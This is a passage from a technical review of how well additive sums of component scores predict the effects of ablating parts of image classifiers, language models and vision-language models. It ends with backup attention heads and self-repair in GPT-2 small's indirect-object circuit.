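where R² is that of the best sum, and cos(ŵ, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of scores. It is 1 if they are proportional. For sets of fixed size, the same holds after subtracting the average from each list.

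The redundant network y = x₁ + 2·max(x₂, x₃) illustrates the formula. Its single effects are (1, 0, 0) and the best scores at α = 0.5 are (1, 1, 1), so the cosine between them is 0.58. The best sum has an R² of 0.75, so its correlation with the output is √0.75 = 0.87. A sum that uses the single effects as scores therefore has a correlation of only 0.58 × 0.87 = 0.50 with the output.

For any one image, R² is the same for COAR and leave-one-out, so the ratio of their correlations equals the ratio of their cosines. Because COAR's cosine is at most 1, leave-one-out's cosine is at most its correlation divided by COAR's. If the averages in the table stand in for a typical image, the cosine between the single effects and the best scores is at most 0.86 in the ViT-B/16, 0.69 in the ResNet-18 and 0.52 in the ResNet-50. At α = 10% it is at most 0.21 in the ResNet-50. Single effects predict poorly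 there mostly because they are the wrong scores for an ablation of that size, and other scores would predict much better.

This gap is unsurprising in a network with so many filters, because each fitted score also reflects interactions with the other missing filters. COAR also has an advantage because Shah and colleagues fitted its scores at the same α at which they tested them. They compared the two methods only at α of 5% and above. Leave-one-out is exact when a single component is missing, so it must become more accurate than COAR at some smaller α, but the crossover point is unknown.

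Rounding may have made the single effects look worse than they are. Shah and colleagues used half-precision numbers to speed up training. If they also used them for the ablated runs, logits between 8 and 16 were stored in steps of about 0.008, which is coarse for measuring the effect of one filter. Among six randomly chosen ResNet-50 filters, each filter's highest COAR score on any image was between 0.019 and 0.042. Rounding would have much less effect on a regression over thousands of runs, each with more than a thousand filters missing.

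### Interactions or too few runs

An ablated network gives the same output every time it processes the same image, so there is no measurement noise in the usual sense. A correlation below 1 must come either from the output not being a sum of component scores, which √R² measures in the formula above, or from errors in the fitted scores, which the cosine measures.

Errors in the scores arise because a finite number of draws contains coincidences. If a filter happened to be missing in several runs where a redundant pair was also missing, the regression gives it some of the blame. For ordinary least squares, treating the interactions as random noise, the cosine is approximately given by

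cos² ≈ R² / (R² + (1 − R²)·N/(m − N)).

The error vanishes if the output is exactly additive, and otherwise it depends on the number of runs per component. Solving for the R² that would produce the measured correlations gives these estimates:

| Network | Runs per component | Measured correlation | Estimate for unlimited runs | Variance the best sum would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 42% |
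| ResNet-50 | 4.4 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 47% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 27% |

Shah and colleagues varied the number of runs, so the formula can be checked against their results. With the ResNet-18, cutting the runs from 50,000 to 10,000 lowered the correlation from 0.70 to 0.65. They do not explain why the full fit reaches only 0.70 here. Starting from 0.70, the formula predicts 0.63 for 10,000 runs and 0.53 for 5,000. With 5,000 runs, they report that COAR still did better than leave-one-out, which reached 0.52. The approximation is therefore about right for this network, though slightly low, and more runs would hardly help because nearly all of the shortfall comes from non-additivity.

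The estimates for the two ImageNet networks are less certain, because Shah and colleagues probably used a penalty when fitting the scores. The regression they write down has no penalty term, but their solver is called fast-l1, after the lasso penalty. They also fitted the ResNet-50 with only 20,000 runs, fewer than its 22,720 unknown scores, so plain least squares would have no unique solution. A good penalty reduces the error in the scores, which would put the true ceiling somewhere between the measured correlation and the estimate in the table. Even if the ceiling is as high as that estimate, interactions account for most of what the sum misses in the ResNet-50. In the ViT-B/16, the shortage of runs may matter almost as much as interactions.

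The fit with 20,000 runs still beat leave-one-out, which needs 22,720 ablated runs. A leave-one-out run measures the exact effect of only one filter, while a run with 1,136 filters missing gives a little information about all of them, under the conditions in which the scores will be used.

Part of the non-additivity comes from the kink in the margin. Suppose that ten logits are each perfectly additive and vary independently and normally with the same mean and variance. The best sum for the margin would then have a correlation of about 0.90, short of 1 only because of the kink. A small fully connected network for CIFAR-10 is close to this case. Shah and colleagues describe it as having one layer, with 3,072 neurons as components. If those neurons feed the logits directly, ablating them changes every logit additively. COAR reached a correlation of 0.85 on this network with half of the neurons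 ablated at a time. The kink and a modest error in the scores would be enough to explain the gap between 0.85 and 1.

A single logit has no kink, so a sum should fit it better than it fits the margin. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on chest X-rays, Shah and colleagues used the logit for an enlarged heart as the output, and COAR reached 0.7 at α = 5% and 0.6 at 10%. The ImageNet version, with the margin as output, had 0.65 and 0.48. The difference is in the expected direction, but the task and the weights also differ, so it can't be attributed to the output alone.

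### The ablation fraction and the kind of ablation

To see how much the choice of α matters, Shah and colleagues fitted two sets of scores to the ResNet-50, one at 5% and one at 10%, and tested both on ablations of 1% to 30%. The scores fitted at 5% predicted small ablations better, and those fitted at 10% predicted large ones better. In an additive network, the best scores would be the same at every α, and errors from fitting on too few runs would lower the correlation by the same factor throughout. Too few runs therefore cannot explain why a given set of scores gets worse as the test moves away from the α of the fit. The decline reflects interactions, which change the best scores and also add to the part of the output that no sum can explain. Shah and colleagues likewise take it as a sign that a linear form may not be expressive enough, and they suggest trying decision trees or kernel methods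 instead.

They chose the α for each network by checking how much an ablation reduced accuracy and how well the margins of the ablated network still correlated with those of the intact one. They wanted to avoid ablations so severe that the damaged network no longer resembled the original. The correlations therefore test the sum only under moderate damage, not for sets of components whose removal wrecks the network.

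Shah and colleagues report that removing 15% of the components causes a large drop in accuracy in ResNets but not in vision transformers (ViTs). This fits with the single effects coming closest to the best scores in the ViT-B/16. If ablations disturb the network less, a component's effect should depend less on which others are missing. But the comparison is not quite fair, because removing 5% of a transformer's weight rows does a different amount of damage from removing 5% of a ResNet's filters. Batch normalization may add to the difference by turning zeroed filters into unusual constants.

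Gentler ablations also improve the fit. In the ResNet-18, Shah and colleagues halved activations instead of zeroing them and fitted the scores at α = 20%. The correlation was above 0.75 at most ablation fractions between 1% and 40%. With zeroing, it had fallen to 0.68 at 15%.

The two toy functions suggest that halving helps because it weakens serial dependence, but that it would not help with redundancy, where either component alone can sustain the output. In y = 2·x₂·x₃, halving one factor lowers the output from 2 to 1, and halving both lowers it to 0.5. The single effects add up to 2 and the joint effect is 1.5, so the sum overshoots by a third, compared with 100% for zeroing. In y = 2·max(x₂, x₃), halving one component changes nothing and halving both lowers the output by 1, so the single effects still miss the joint effect entirely.

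### Later methods

COAR's main practical drawback is that it needs many model runs for every new input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) addresses the same problem in attributing outputs to parts of the input text rather than to components. It notes that fitting a separate additive model for each example may require a prohibitive amount of computation. It instead fits one function to a small number of random ablations, then reuses that function to compute scores for new examples from quantities the language model already produces, such as its attention weights. A similar method for components would need features that show how a component's effect changes from one input to the next.

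Other papers compute component scores without regression. *DePass* (2025) splits the hidden state in each layer into one part per attention head, plus one for what the layer passes on unchanged, and follows the parts through the rest of the network. To test this, it masks components of Llama-2-7b-chat in order of importance and measures accuracy. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranks the heads and MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then ablates or restores the top-ranked ones step by step while tracking the model's confidence.

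These tests are easier than Shah and colleagues' test in that only the order of the scores matters, but harder in that the sets consist of the most important components instead of random ones.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) obtains linearity by freezing part of the network. Attention heads and MLPs both select among stored values, then add up what they selected. If the selections stay as they were in the intact run, the whole transformer becomes a linear graph that shows how much each component passes to another. Ablating a component also changes the selections, so the frozen graph can only approximate the effect. Chen and colleagues report that their scores nonetheless predict ablation effects in language models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

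## Language and vision-language models

Shah and colleagues also applied COAR, without changes, to two language models. GPT-2 predicted the next token in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, answered yes-or-no questions about passages from the BoolQ dataset. A sum of scores predicted the effects of ablations in both models, but much better in one than in the other.

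| | GPT-2 on TinyStories | Phi-2 on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 64,512 weight vectors | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors |
| Output | Correct-class margin, averaged over all tokens of a story | Margin between "yes" and "no" |
| Inputs | 1,000 stories | 500 questions |
| Ablated runs | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| α in the fit | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Correlation at α = 5% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Correlation at α = 2.5% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
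| Correlation at α = 1% | 0.89 | 0.66 |

The rescaled sum explains 72% of the variance in GPT-2's output and 44% in Phi-2's at the α used for the fit. Shah and colleagues report no leave-one-out scores for either model, so we can't tell how much the regression improves on single effects, although we can for the image classifiers.

GPT-2's weight vectors are probably a different kind of component from the vision transformer's weight rows. The total of 64,512 comes to 5,376 per block, which is the number of rows if each matrix has one row per input, as in the standard GPT-2 code: 768 for the query, key and value matrix, 768 for the attention output, and 768 and 3,072 for the two MLP matrices. Zeroing such a row removes the effect of one input coordinate, whereas zeroing a row in the ViT-B/16 removes one output coordinate. The two correlations are therefore not directly comparable, even though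 the architectures are similar.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Shah and colleagues do not explain why GPT-2 does so much better than Phi-2. They tested the effect of the number of runs only on image classifiers and did not vary the output or the block size in either language model. All the following explanations are therefore conjecture, though some can be roughly quantified.

The shortage of runs probably explains much of the gap between GPT-2 and Phi-2. GPT-2 had 3.1 runs per component and Phi-2 only 1.8. Under the least-squares formula from the previous section, the correlation would be about 0.90 for GPT-2 and 0.83 for Phi-2 if runs were unlimited, which would shrink the gap from 0.19 to 0.07. With as many runs per component as GPT-2, Phi-2 would reach a correlation of about 0.75. As with the image classifiers, the true correlations with unlimited runs are lower than these estimates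 if Shah and colleagues used a penalty in the fit.

However, having too few runs can't explain everything. Doubling α from 2.5% to 5% lowers the correlation by 2% in GPT-2 and by 12% in Phi-2. As in the ResNet-50, this drop reflects interactions between components, so those interactions are probably stronger in Phi-2.

Averaging over tokens may help GPT-2. The best component scores for the average margin are the averages of the best scores for each token's margin. If the tokens in a story depend on mostly the same components, but the non-additive part of the output differs from token to token, averaging preserves the additive part and cancels much of the rest. If the additive part were identical for all tokens and the remainders were uncorrelated, averaging over ten tokens would raise an R² of 0.44 to 0.89. Real stories must fall well short of this extreme, but BoolQ has only one answer per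 question, so it gets no benefit from averaging.

The kink in the margin, by contrast, should by itself have made Phi-2 easier to predict than GPT-2. Phi-2 has only "yes" and "no" to choose from, so its strongest wrong answer is always the same one and its margin is a plain difference of two logits. GPT-2's strongest wrong token can be any of some 50,000 and may change with every ablation.

The effect of using coarser blocks depends on how similar neighbouring weight vectors are in their effects and interactions. If the effects of the ten vectors in a block have the same sign and size, and so do their interactions with other vectors, grouping them makes each score ten times larger and each pair interaction a hundred times larger. It also leaves a tenth as many scores and a hundredth as many pairs. In the variance formula, the pairs' contribution therefore grows tenfold relative to that of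 the main effects, and the sum fits worse. If the effects and interactions have random signs, they partly cancel within a block, and grouping makes no difference on average.

The models and tasks also differ. Answering a question about a passage may involve longer chains of computation than continuing a simple story, which would mean more serial dependence. Refitting GPT-2's scores to the margin of a single token could separate some of these explanations without new runs.

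### Attention heads in vision-language models

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted component attribution to much coarser components and much larger ablations. A vision-language model turns an image into hundreds of image tokens, which a language model then processes together with the text. The task was to name the main object in a photograph in one word. For each model, Kim and colleagues collected 200 photographs on which it answered correctly.

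Kim and colleagues used a narrower ablation than the ones described so far. When a head moves information from image tokens to text tokens, it compares a query from the text token with a key from each image token and adds up the image tokens' values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The researchers replaced the image keys and values in the ablated heads with averages over 100 other photographs and recomputed the attention. An ablated head therefore still receives information from the text, but none specific to the original image.

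The output is the logit of the correct answer minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Kim and colleagues rescaled it to be 1 in the intact model and 0 when every head is ablated. For each photograph, they ablated a random 75% of the heads in each of 10,000 runs. They fitted a constant and one score per head to 80% of the runs, using an elastic net, a regression that penalizes both the absolute values and the squares of the scores. They tested the fit on the remaining 20%.

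| Model | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. The smallest model has the best fit, but size does not reliably predict fit, since InternVL2.5-2B and Qwen2-VL-2B are about the same size but differ by 0.11 in R². In every row, R² is close to the square of the correlation, so the predictions are right in scale and offset as well as in relative size, at least at the ablation fraction used for the fit.

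LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads and the fit used 8,000 runs, or almost eight per head, so runs were less scarce than in the tests of COAR on language models. By the same formula as before, unlimited runs would raise the correlation only from 0.91 to about 0.92. By this estimate, interactions account for about 15% of the variance, which is nearly all of what the sum misses. The computation is also modest, at about 0.81 GPU hours per photograph.

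In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores depend little on the wording of the question. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write nine other prompts for the same task, and the scores from these prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with those from the original. Photographs of similar objects also tended to have similar scores.

### Single heads and redundancy

When the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B are ablated one at a time, no single head accounts for more than 5% of the output in 80% of cases. Kim and colleagues conclude that many heads contribute to the output, and they suggest that other heads may compensate for a missing one. But small effects alone are not evidence of compensation, because an additive model would also produce them. If such a model had 1,024 heads, their individual effects would add up to 100% and average about 0.1%, so a head with a 5% effect would be exceptionally important. Showing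 redundancy would require a total well below 100%.

Kim and colleagues compared the fitted scores with single effects by how well each ranks the heads. They did not use the single effects to predict the output of other ablations, so there is no R² to compare with the 0.82. To test faithfulness, they started with every head ablated, restored heads from the most to the least important, and counted how many it took for the output to exceed 0.8. To test completeness, they started with the intact model, ablated heads in the same order, and counted how many it took for the output to fall below 0.2. Both tests took fewer heads with the ranking by fitted scores than with a ranking by single effects or by how much each head attends to the image.

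The two counts can also be used to test additivity, although Kim and colleagues don't present them that way. Let S be the top-ranked heads and R all the others. The output runs from 0 to 1, so in an additive model the output with only S intact and the output with only R intact would always add up to 1. S alone would then give more than 0.8 exactly when R alone gave less than 0.2, so both tests would need the same number of heads.

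Completeness needed far more heads than faithfulness, and the difference grew with model size. The heads S that are enough to bring the output above 0.8 are not enough to bring it below 0.2 when ablated, because the remaining heads R can still supply much of the answer. The interaction between S and R is the amount by which their separate outputs add up to more than 1. For example, if S alone gave 0.8 and R alone gave 0.5, the interaction would be 0.3. Kim and colleagues also interpret the difference in head counts as a sign of redundant heads. The models therefore contain substantial redundancy, even though a sum explains around four fifths of the variance or more.

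### How a sum can fit with 75% of the heads missing

Shah and colleagues kept α at 5% or 10% in their main tests to limit the damage. Zeroing three quarters of the weight rows in a ViT would leave almost nothing that works, but an α of 75% is less destructive in the vision-language models. Even with every head ablated, the MLPs still work, the heads still process the question, and the image parts of the attention have plausible average values. The model can no longer use the photograph, but it can still produce language.

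The route from the image to the answer is also short. Kim and colleagues found that most of the image information goes directly to the last few text tokens, which make up "ASSISTANT:". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letting only three of these tokens receive image information preserved 97.7% of the output. The important heads are mostly in the middle and later layers, and each adds its contribution to the residual stream at the same few positions. Ablating one head does not change the image tokens that the others read. It can change their queries, but the heads have less opportunity to affect one another than they would if every component worked on the damaged output of the layer before.

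The number of components also matters. If all scores have the same size and all pair interactions have the same size, then in a model with 1,024 heads at α = 75%, the pairs contribute less variance than the main effects as long as an interaction is smaller than about a tenth of a score. For the 82,944 weight rows of the ViT-B/16 at α = 5%, the interaction must be smaller than about 1/44 of a score. This limit is stricter despite the smaller α because there are many more components.

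A further reason is that redundancy can be less visible when most heads are missing. Suppose that eight heads, among many others, carry the same information about the image, and that any four of them are enough. The output is k/4 if k of the eight are intact and k is less than 4, and it is 1 otherwise. A researcher who ablates each head with probability α and fits the best sum gets these results:

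| α | Score of each head | R² | Predicted output with all heads intact (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 12.5% | 0.0016 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.71 | 1.36 |
| 75% | 0.232 | 0.97 | 1.89 |
| 87.5% | 0.248 | 0.998 | 1.99 |

At α = 5%, more than four of the eight heads are almost never ablated at once, so the output hardly varies and the sum explains almost none of that variation. At 75%, only two heads are intact on average. Each additional intact head then adds about a quarter of the full output, so the relation is nearly linear and the sum fits closely. But the same scores predict an output of 1.89 for the intact model, almost twice the true value.

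This function reproduces several of the findings in the vision-language models. Ablating any single head has no effect. Four heads are enough for faithfulness, but completeness requires ablating all eight, since one remaining head still gives 0.25. Kim and colleagues varied the ablation fraction from 12.5% to 87.5% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that scores fitted at more than 50% needed fewer heads to pass the two tests, with stable results above that level. The function would also explain this. In the example, the scores barely change between 75% and 87.5%, but at 12.5% they are close to zero, so the regression could hardly distinguish the eight heads from the rest.

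Kim and colleagues attribute the better rankings to ablating many heads at once, which they say mitigates the interactions between heads. More accurately, the regression averages over the interactions, and at 75% ablation it averages over states where most of a head's substitutes are missing too. They judged ablation fractions only by the number of heads needed, not by R², so it is unknown whether a sum would also fit well at 12.5%, or whether scores fitted at 75% would predict the effects of such small ablations.

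Scores fitted at a small α estimate what a nearly intact network would lose, so they suit someone who wants to prune or edit a few components. Scores fitted at a large α are better for finding a small set of heads that can do the task alone. The two scores can differ without either being wrong, because a head with seven substitutes adds almost nothing to a nearly intact network but can be valuable when few other heads remain.

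### Later sums fitted to language models

Later work has mostly used fitted sums to choose heads rather than to predict outputs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) ablates heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and measures accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each experiment ablates heads within three layers, so it has 96 components. The paper uses a lasso sum as a baseline for choosing which heads to keep, and the sum does worse than a model that includes interaction terms.

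The newest fitted sum found for language models is in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which is about one model passing its internal states to another. To find the sending model's most important heads, the paper tests 200 random masks, each zeroing about 5% of the 1,152 query heads. It then fits a lasso that uses the masks to predict the two models' joint accuracy on 100 problems in mathematics or science. The paper calls the sum a "ranking heuristic" and explicitly does not assume that heads act independently.

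Two hundred runs are too few to estimate all 1,152 scores reliably. Even if the effects were perfectly additive, comparing the runs with and without a given head would give an error about 2.4 times the size of a typical score, because so many other heads vary at the same time. A lasso can do better if only a few heads matter much, but it cannot give reliable scores for the rest.

Among these studies, the largest models with a published fit are the two 13-billion-parameter LLaVA models, and the newest are the InternVL2.5 models from December 2024. The largest text-only model with a published fit is still Phi-2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is larger, but its sum was used for pruning, without a published fit. It is still an open question how well a sum would fit the much larger language models of 2026.

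Sparse random masks are also of little use for detecting redundancy between particular heads, because at α = 5% most pairs of heads are never ablated together in a set of 200 masks. Gong and colleagues found that ablating a random set of eleven heads in GPT-2 small had roughly the effect predicted from ablating each head alone. This was not true of the eleven heads they chose to include a task's main heads and their backups.

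## Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Ablating the eleven heads together did almost twice the damage predicted by summing their individual effects. Researchers had already mapped the circuit these heads belong to, head by head, so the sum's error can be traced to particular heads and to what they read and write.

### The task and the circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. One can solve the task by listing the names so far, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The measured output is the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the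 margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Researchers still use the task as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They replaced what one head sends along a chosen path with what it sends when the model reads a sentence with other names, and kept the heads for which this changed the margin. They found 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

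| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
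| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident while checking that they had not overlooked any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, and the margin fell by only 5%. They then repeated the search in the ablated model and kept the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, 11.2 favours the repeated name, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

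### Where the sum fails

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with zero ablation on a single template, where the intact margin is 2.57, and compared joint effects with sums of single effects.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the sum of the scores nearly matches the effect of ablation. The error comes from the interaction between the groups, which is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Ablating the backups causes a fall of 0.30 in the intact model but 1.02 once the name movers have been ablated. Better scores would not remove this error, because any additive model that correctly predicts a fall of 0.28 for the name movers and 0.30 for the backups must predict 0.58 for both, less than half the actual 1.30.

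A sum predicts much better if the effect of each backup is measured with the name movers already removed. Ablating one backup then lowers the margin by 0.102 on average, which adds up to 0.82 over all eight. Adding the 0.28 for the name movers gives 1.10, while the measured drop is 1.30. The remaining gap suggests that the backups also partly compensate for one another.

Gong and colleagues report a roughly additive result for a random set of eleven heads but give no exact figure. A roughly additive result would be expected if the interaction is concentrated in the name movers and backups, because a random eleven of the 144 heads includes at least one head from each group only about one time in ten, and all three name movers about once in 3,000 draws.

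Wang and colleagues found the same contrast between random and chosen sets when they tested whether their circuit was complete. They removed a set of heads K from both the full model and the circuit, then compared the two margins. The margins were close when K was a random subset of the circuit or one whole class of heads. But when they built sets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes in ways the researchers could not interpret.

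### How the backups take over

A head's direct contribution is the part of the logit margin that comes from what the head writes into the residual stream, excluding its effect through later components. Gong and colleagues measured this contribution before and after removing the name movers.

| Source | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
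| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' direct contribution is almost as large as the whole margin, yet ablating them reduces the margin by only about a ninth. Half of the compensation comes from the backup heads and half from the other 133 heads. Gong and colleagues do not break down the 133 heads' share, but part of it probably comes from the negative name movers. Wang and colleagues had already found that these heads write less strongly against the right name after the ablation, and that head 10.7 switches to supporting it.

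The backup heads can take over because most of them already attend to the correct name. From the last position, they give it 19% of their attention on average, compared with 3% for other heads. Head 10.6, a typical backup, gives the correct name 29% of its attention in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the margin. After the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21.

Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond in this way. Heads in the same layer read the same input, so ablating name movers 9.6 and 9.9 cannot change what these two backups compute, and 10.0 is in a later layer. Their direct contributions can change only because the final normalization divides by a different number. Ablating 9.6 or 9.9 changes the input to the four backups in layer 10, but ablating 10.0 does not.

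The backups also respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues removed a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of the name movers' output, the average effect of ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This increase is almost proportional to the missing output, with no threshold at which the backups switch on, so halving the name movers' activations would produce about half of the full interaction.

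To test whether the backups' extra contribution matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85. This confirms that the backups account for part of the repair, but the further loss is only about half of the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had grown. Other components presumably respond to the frozen backups, and normalization still rescales the backups' outputs.

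If nothing else in the network reacted, the interaction between the two groups would equal the rise in the backups' direct contribution, because ablating the backups in the intact model misses that rise. The rise is 1.11 in the table of direct contributions, but the measured interaction is 0.72, so reactions elsewhere in the network offset about a third of the rise.

### Self-repair in other models

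Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup heads. Dropout switches off random activations during training, which would favor networks with redundant components. *The Hydra Effect* tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. The prompts asked for facts, such as the sport an athlete plays, and each ablation replaced the output of a whole attention layer. Later layers still compensated. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after layer 18 was ablated. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2.

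In the middle layers of the model, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from late MLPs rather than from other attention layers taking over. Late MLPs normally suppress the most likely answer, and they suppress it less once an attention layer that promoted it is removed. At layer 23 of 32, this weaker suppression accounted for almost the entire response.

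Such a release of suppression produces an interaction even though neither component can replace the other. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one reads that value and subtracts 0.7 times as much, leaving an output of 0.3. Ablating the first component lowers the output by only 0.3, because the second then subtracts nothing. Ablating the second raises the output by 0.7, and ablating both lowers it by 0.3. If effects are measured as drops in the output, the single effects add up to −0.4 and the joint effect is 0.3, so the interaction is +0.7, although both steps are linear. A positive interaction alone therefore doesn't prove that one component is a backup for the other.

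In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the study of self-repair from whole layers and special tasks to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in a head's direct contribution and the change in the logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They replaced heads' outputs with activations from unrelated text and found self-repair in many later layers of several model families. In Pythia-1B, measured over a million tokens, the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation made the right answer more likely.

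Part of this repair comes from the final normalization alone, because ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so that normalization amplifies what remains. Let k be the intact size divided by the size after the ablation, and let Δd be the change in the head's direct contribution. If the head has no other components after it, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (k − 1)·logit + k·Δd.

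With a logit of 10, a contribution of 0.5 and k = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% rescaling makes up for almost 40% of the lost contribution. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most, k was above 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they present this only as a rough indication.

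Much of the rest came from MLP neurons that suppress less after the ablation. A few neurons account for a large share of this effect on any one token, but which neurons they are varies from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most important for the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A fixed list of backup components would be hard pressed to capture this.

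The backup name movers don't seem to serve only as backups. Rushing and Nanda observed them moving names in ordinary text while the model was intact. They also fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to move names. Several heads may be able to respond to the same cue, with the first to respond canceling it for the others, so removing the name movers would leave the cue in place for the backups. Rushing and Nanda connect this explanation to the idea that each layer improves on a running guess at the answer. They also note evidence against it as a general account, since induction and previous-token heads did not appear to be repaired in the same way.

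### Finding backups by ablating twice

These studies showed that later components compensate for a missing head and measured by how much. Gong and colleagues add a way to search for the heads that do so. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a primary set P that the researcher has chosen, here the three name movers, and ablates every other head twice, once with P present and once with P removed. The score of a head u is

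growth(u) = E(effect of u with P removed) − E(effect of u with P present).

The effect is the list of changes in all 50,257 logits, and E turns it into one number. Write vₖ for the change in the logit of token k, pₖ for the token's probability in the intact model and v̄ for the average change weighted by these probabilities. Then E is

Σ pₖ(vₖ − v̄)²,

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the changes. It is zero if all logits shift by the same amount, which would leave the model's predictions unchanged. The calculation does not use the right answer.

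By the Möbius expansion, removing P changes a head's effect by the sum of all interactions that contain the head and at least one member of P. Two runs per head are therefore enough to measure this total without measuring each term separately. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, this takes 283 runs on top of the intact one, compared with 567 for measuring only the pair interactions.

The second ablation is needed because of an argument about what the intact model can reveal. Take a network with logits

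base + [q + (1 − q)·a]·w,

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, a is the activation of a backup, and w is a fixed list of logit changes. A second head has the same activation but does not appear in the formula at all. With q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of a. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to a is zero, exactly as for the irrelevant head. Any score based on a head's own activation, gradient and single effect in the intact model must therefore rate the two equally. With q = 0 the bracket equals a, so ablating the backup now removes w entirely, while ablating the other head still does nothing.

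For on/off values, the bracket equals max(q, a), the redundant pair from the hand-worked examples. The proof covers only perfectly dormant backups and scores computed from one head at a time. Real backups show other signs of their role, such as their attention to the right name.

### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues measured success by the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

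| Ranking of the 141 heads | Name movers | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the single effect | Present | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Present | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after removal | Removed | 0.758 |
| Growth | Both states | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two effect sizes | Both states | 0.984 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity | Present | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Present | 0.96 |

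The gradient-based score already includes a correction meant to deal with self-repair. The last two rows show that a researcher can find these backups from the intact model by comparing heads with the name movers or by knowing which name is right. The growth score also requires knowing the name movers, but not the right name, and it measures a causal effect rather than a resemblance.

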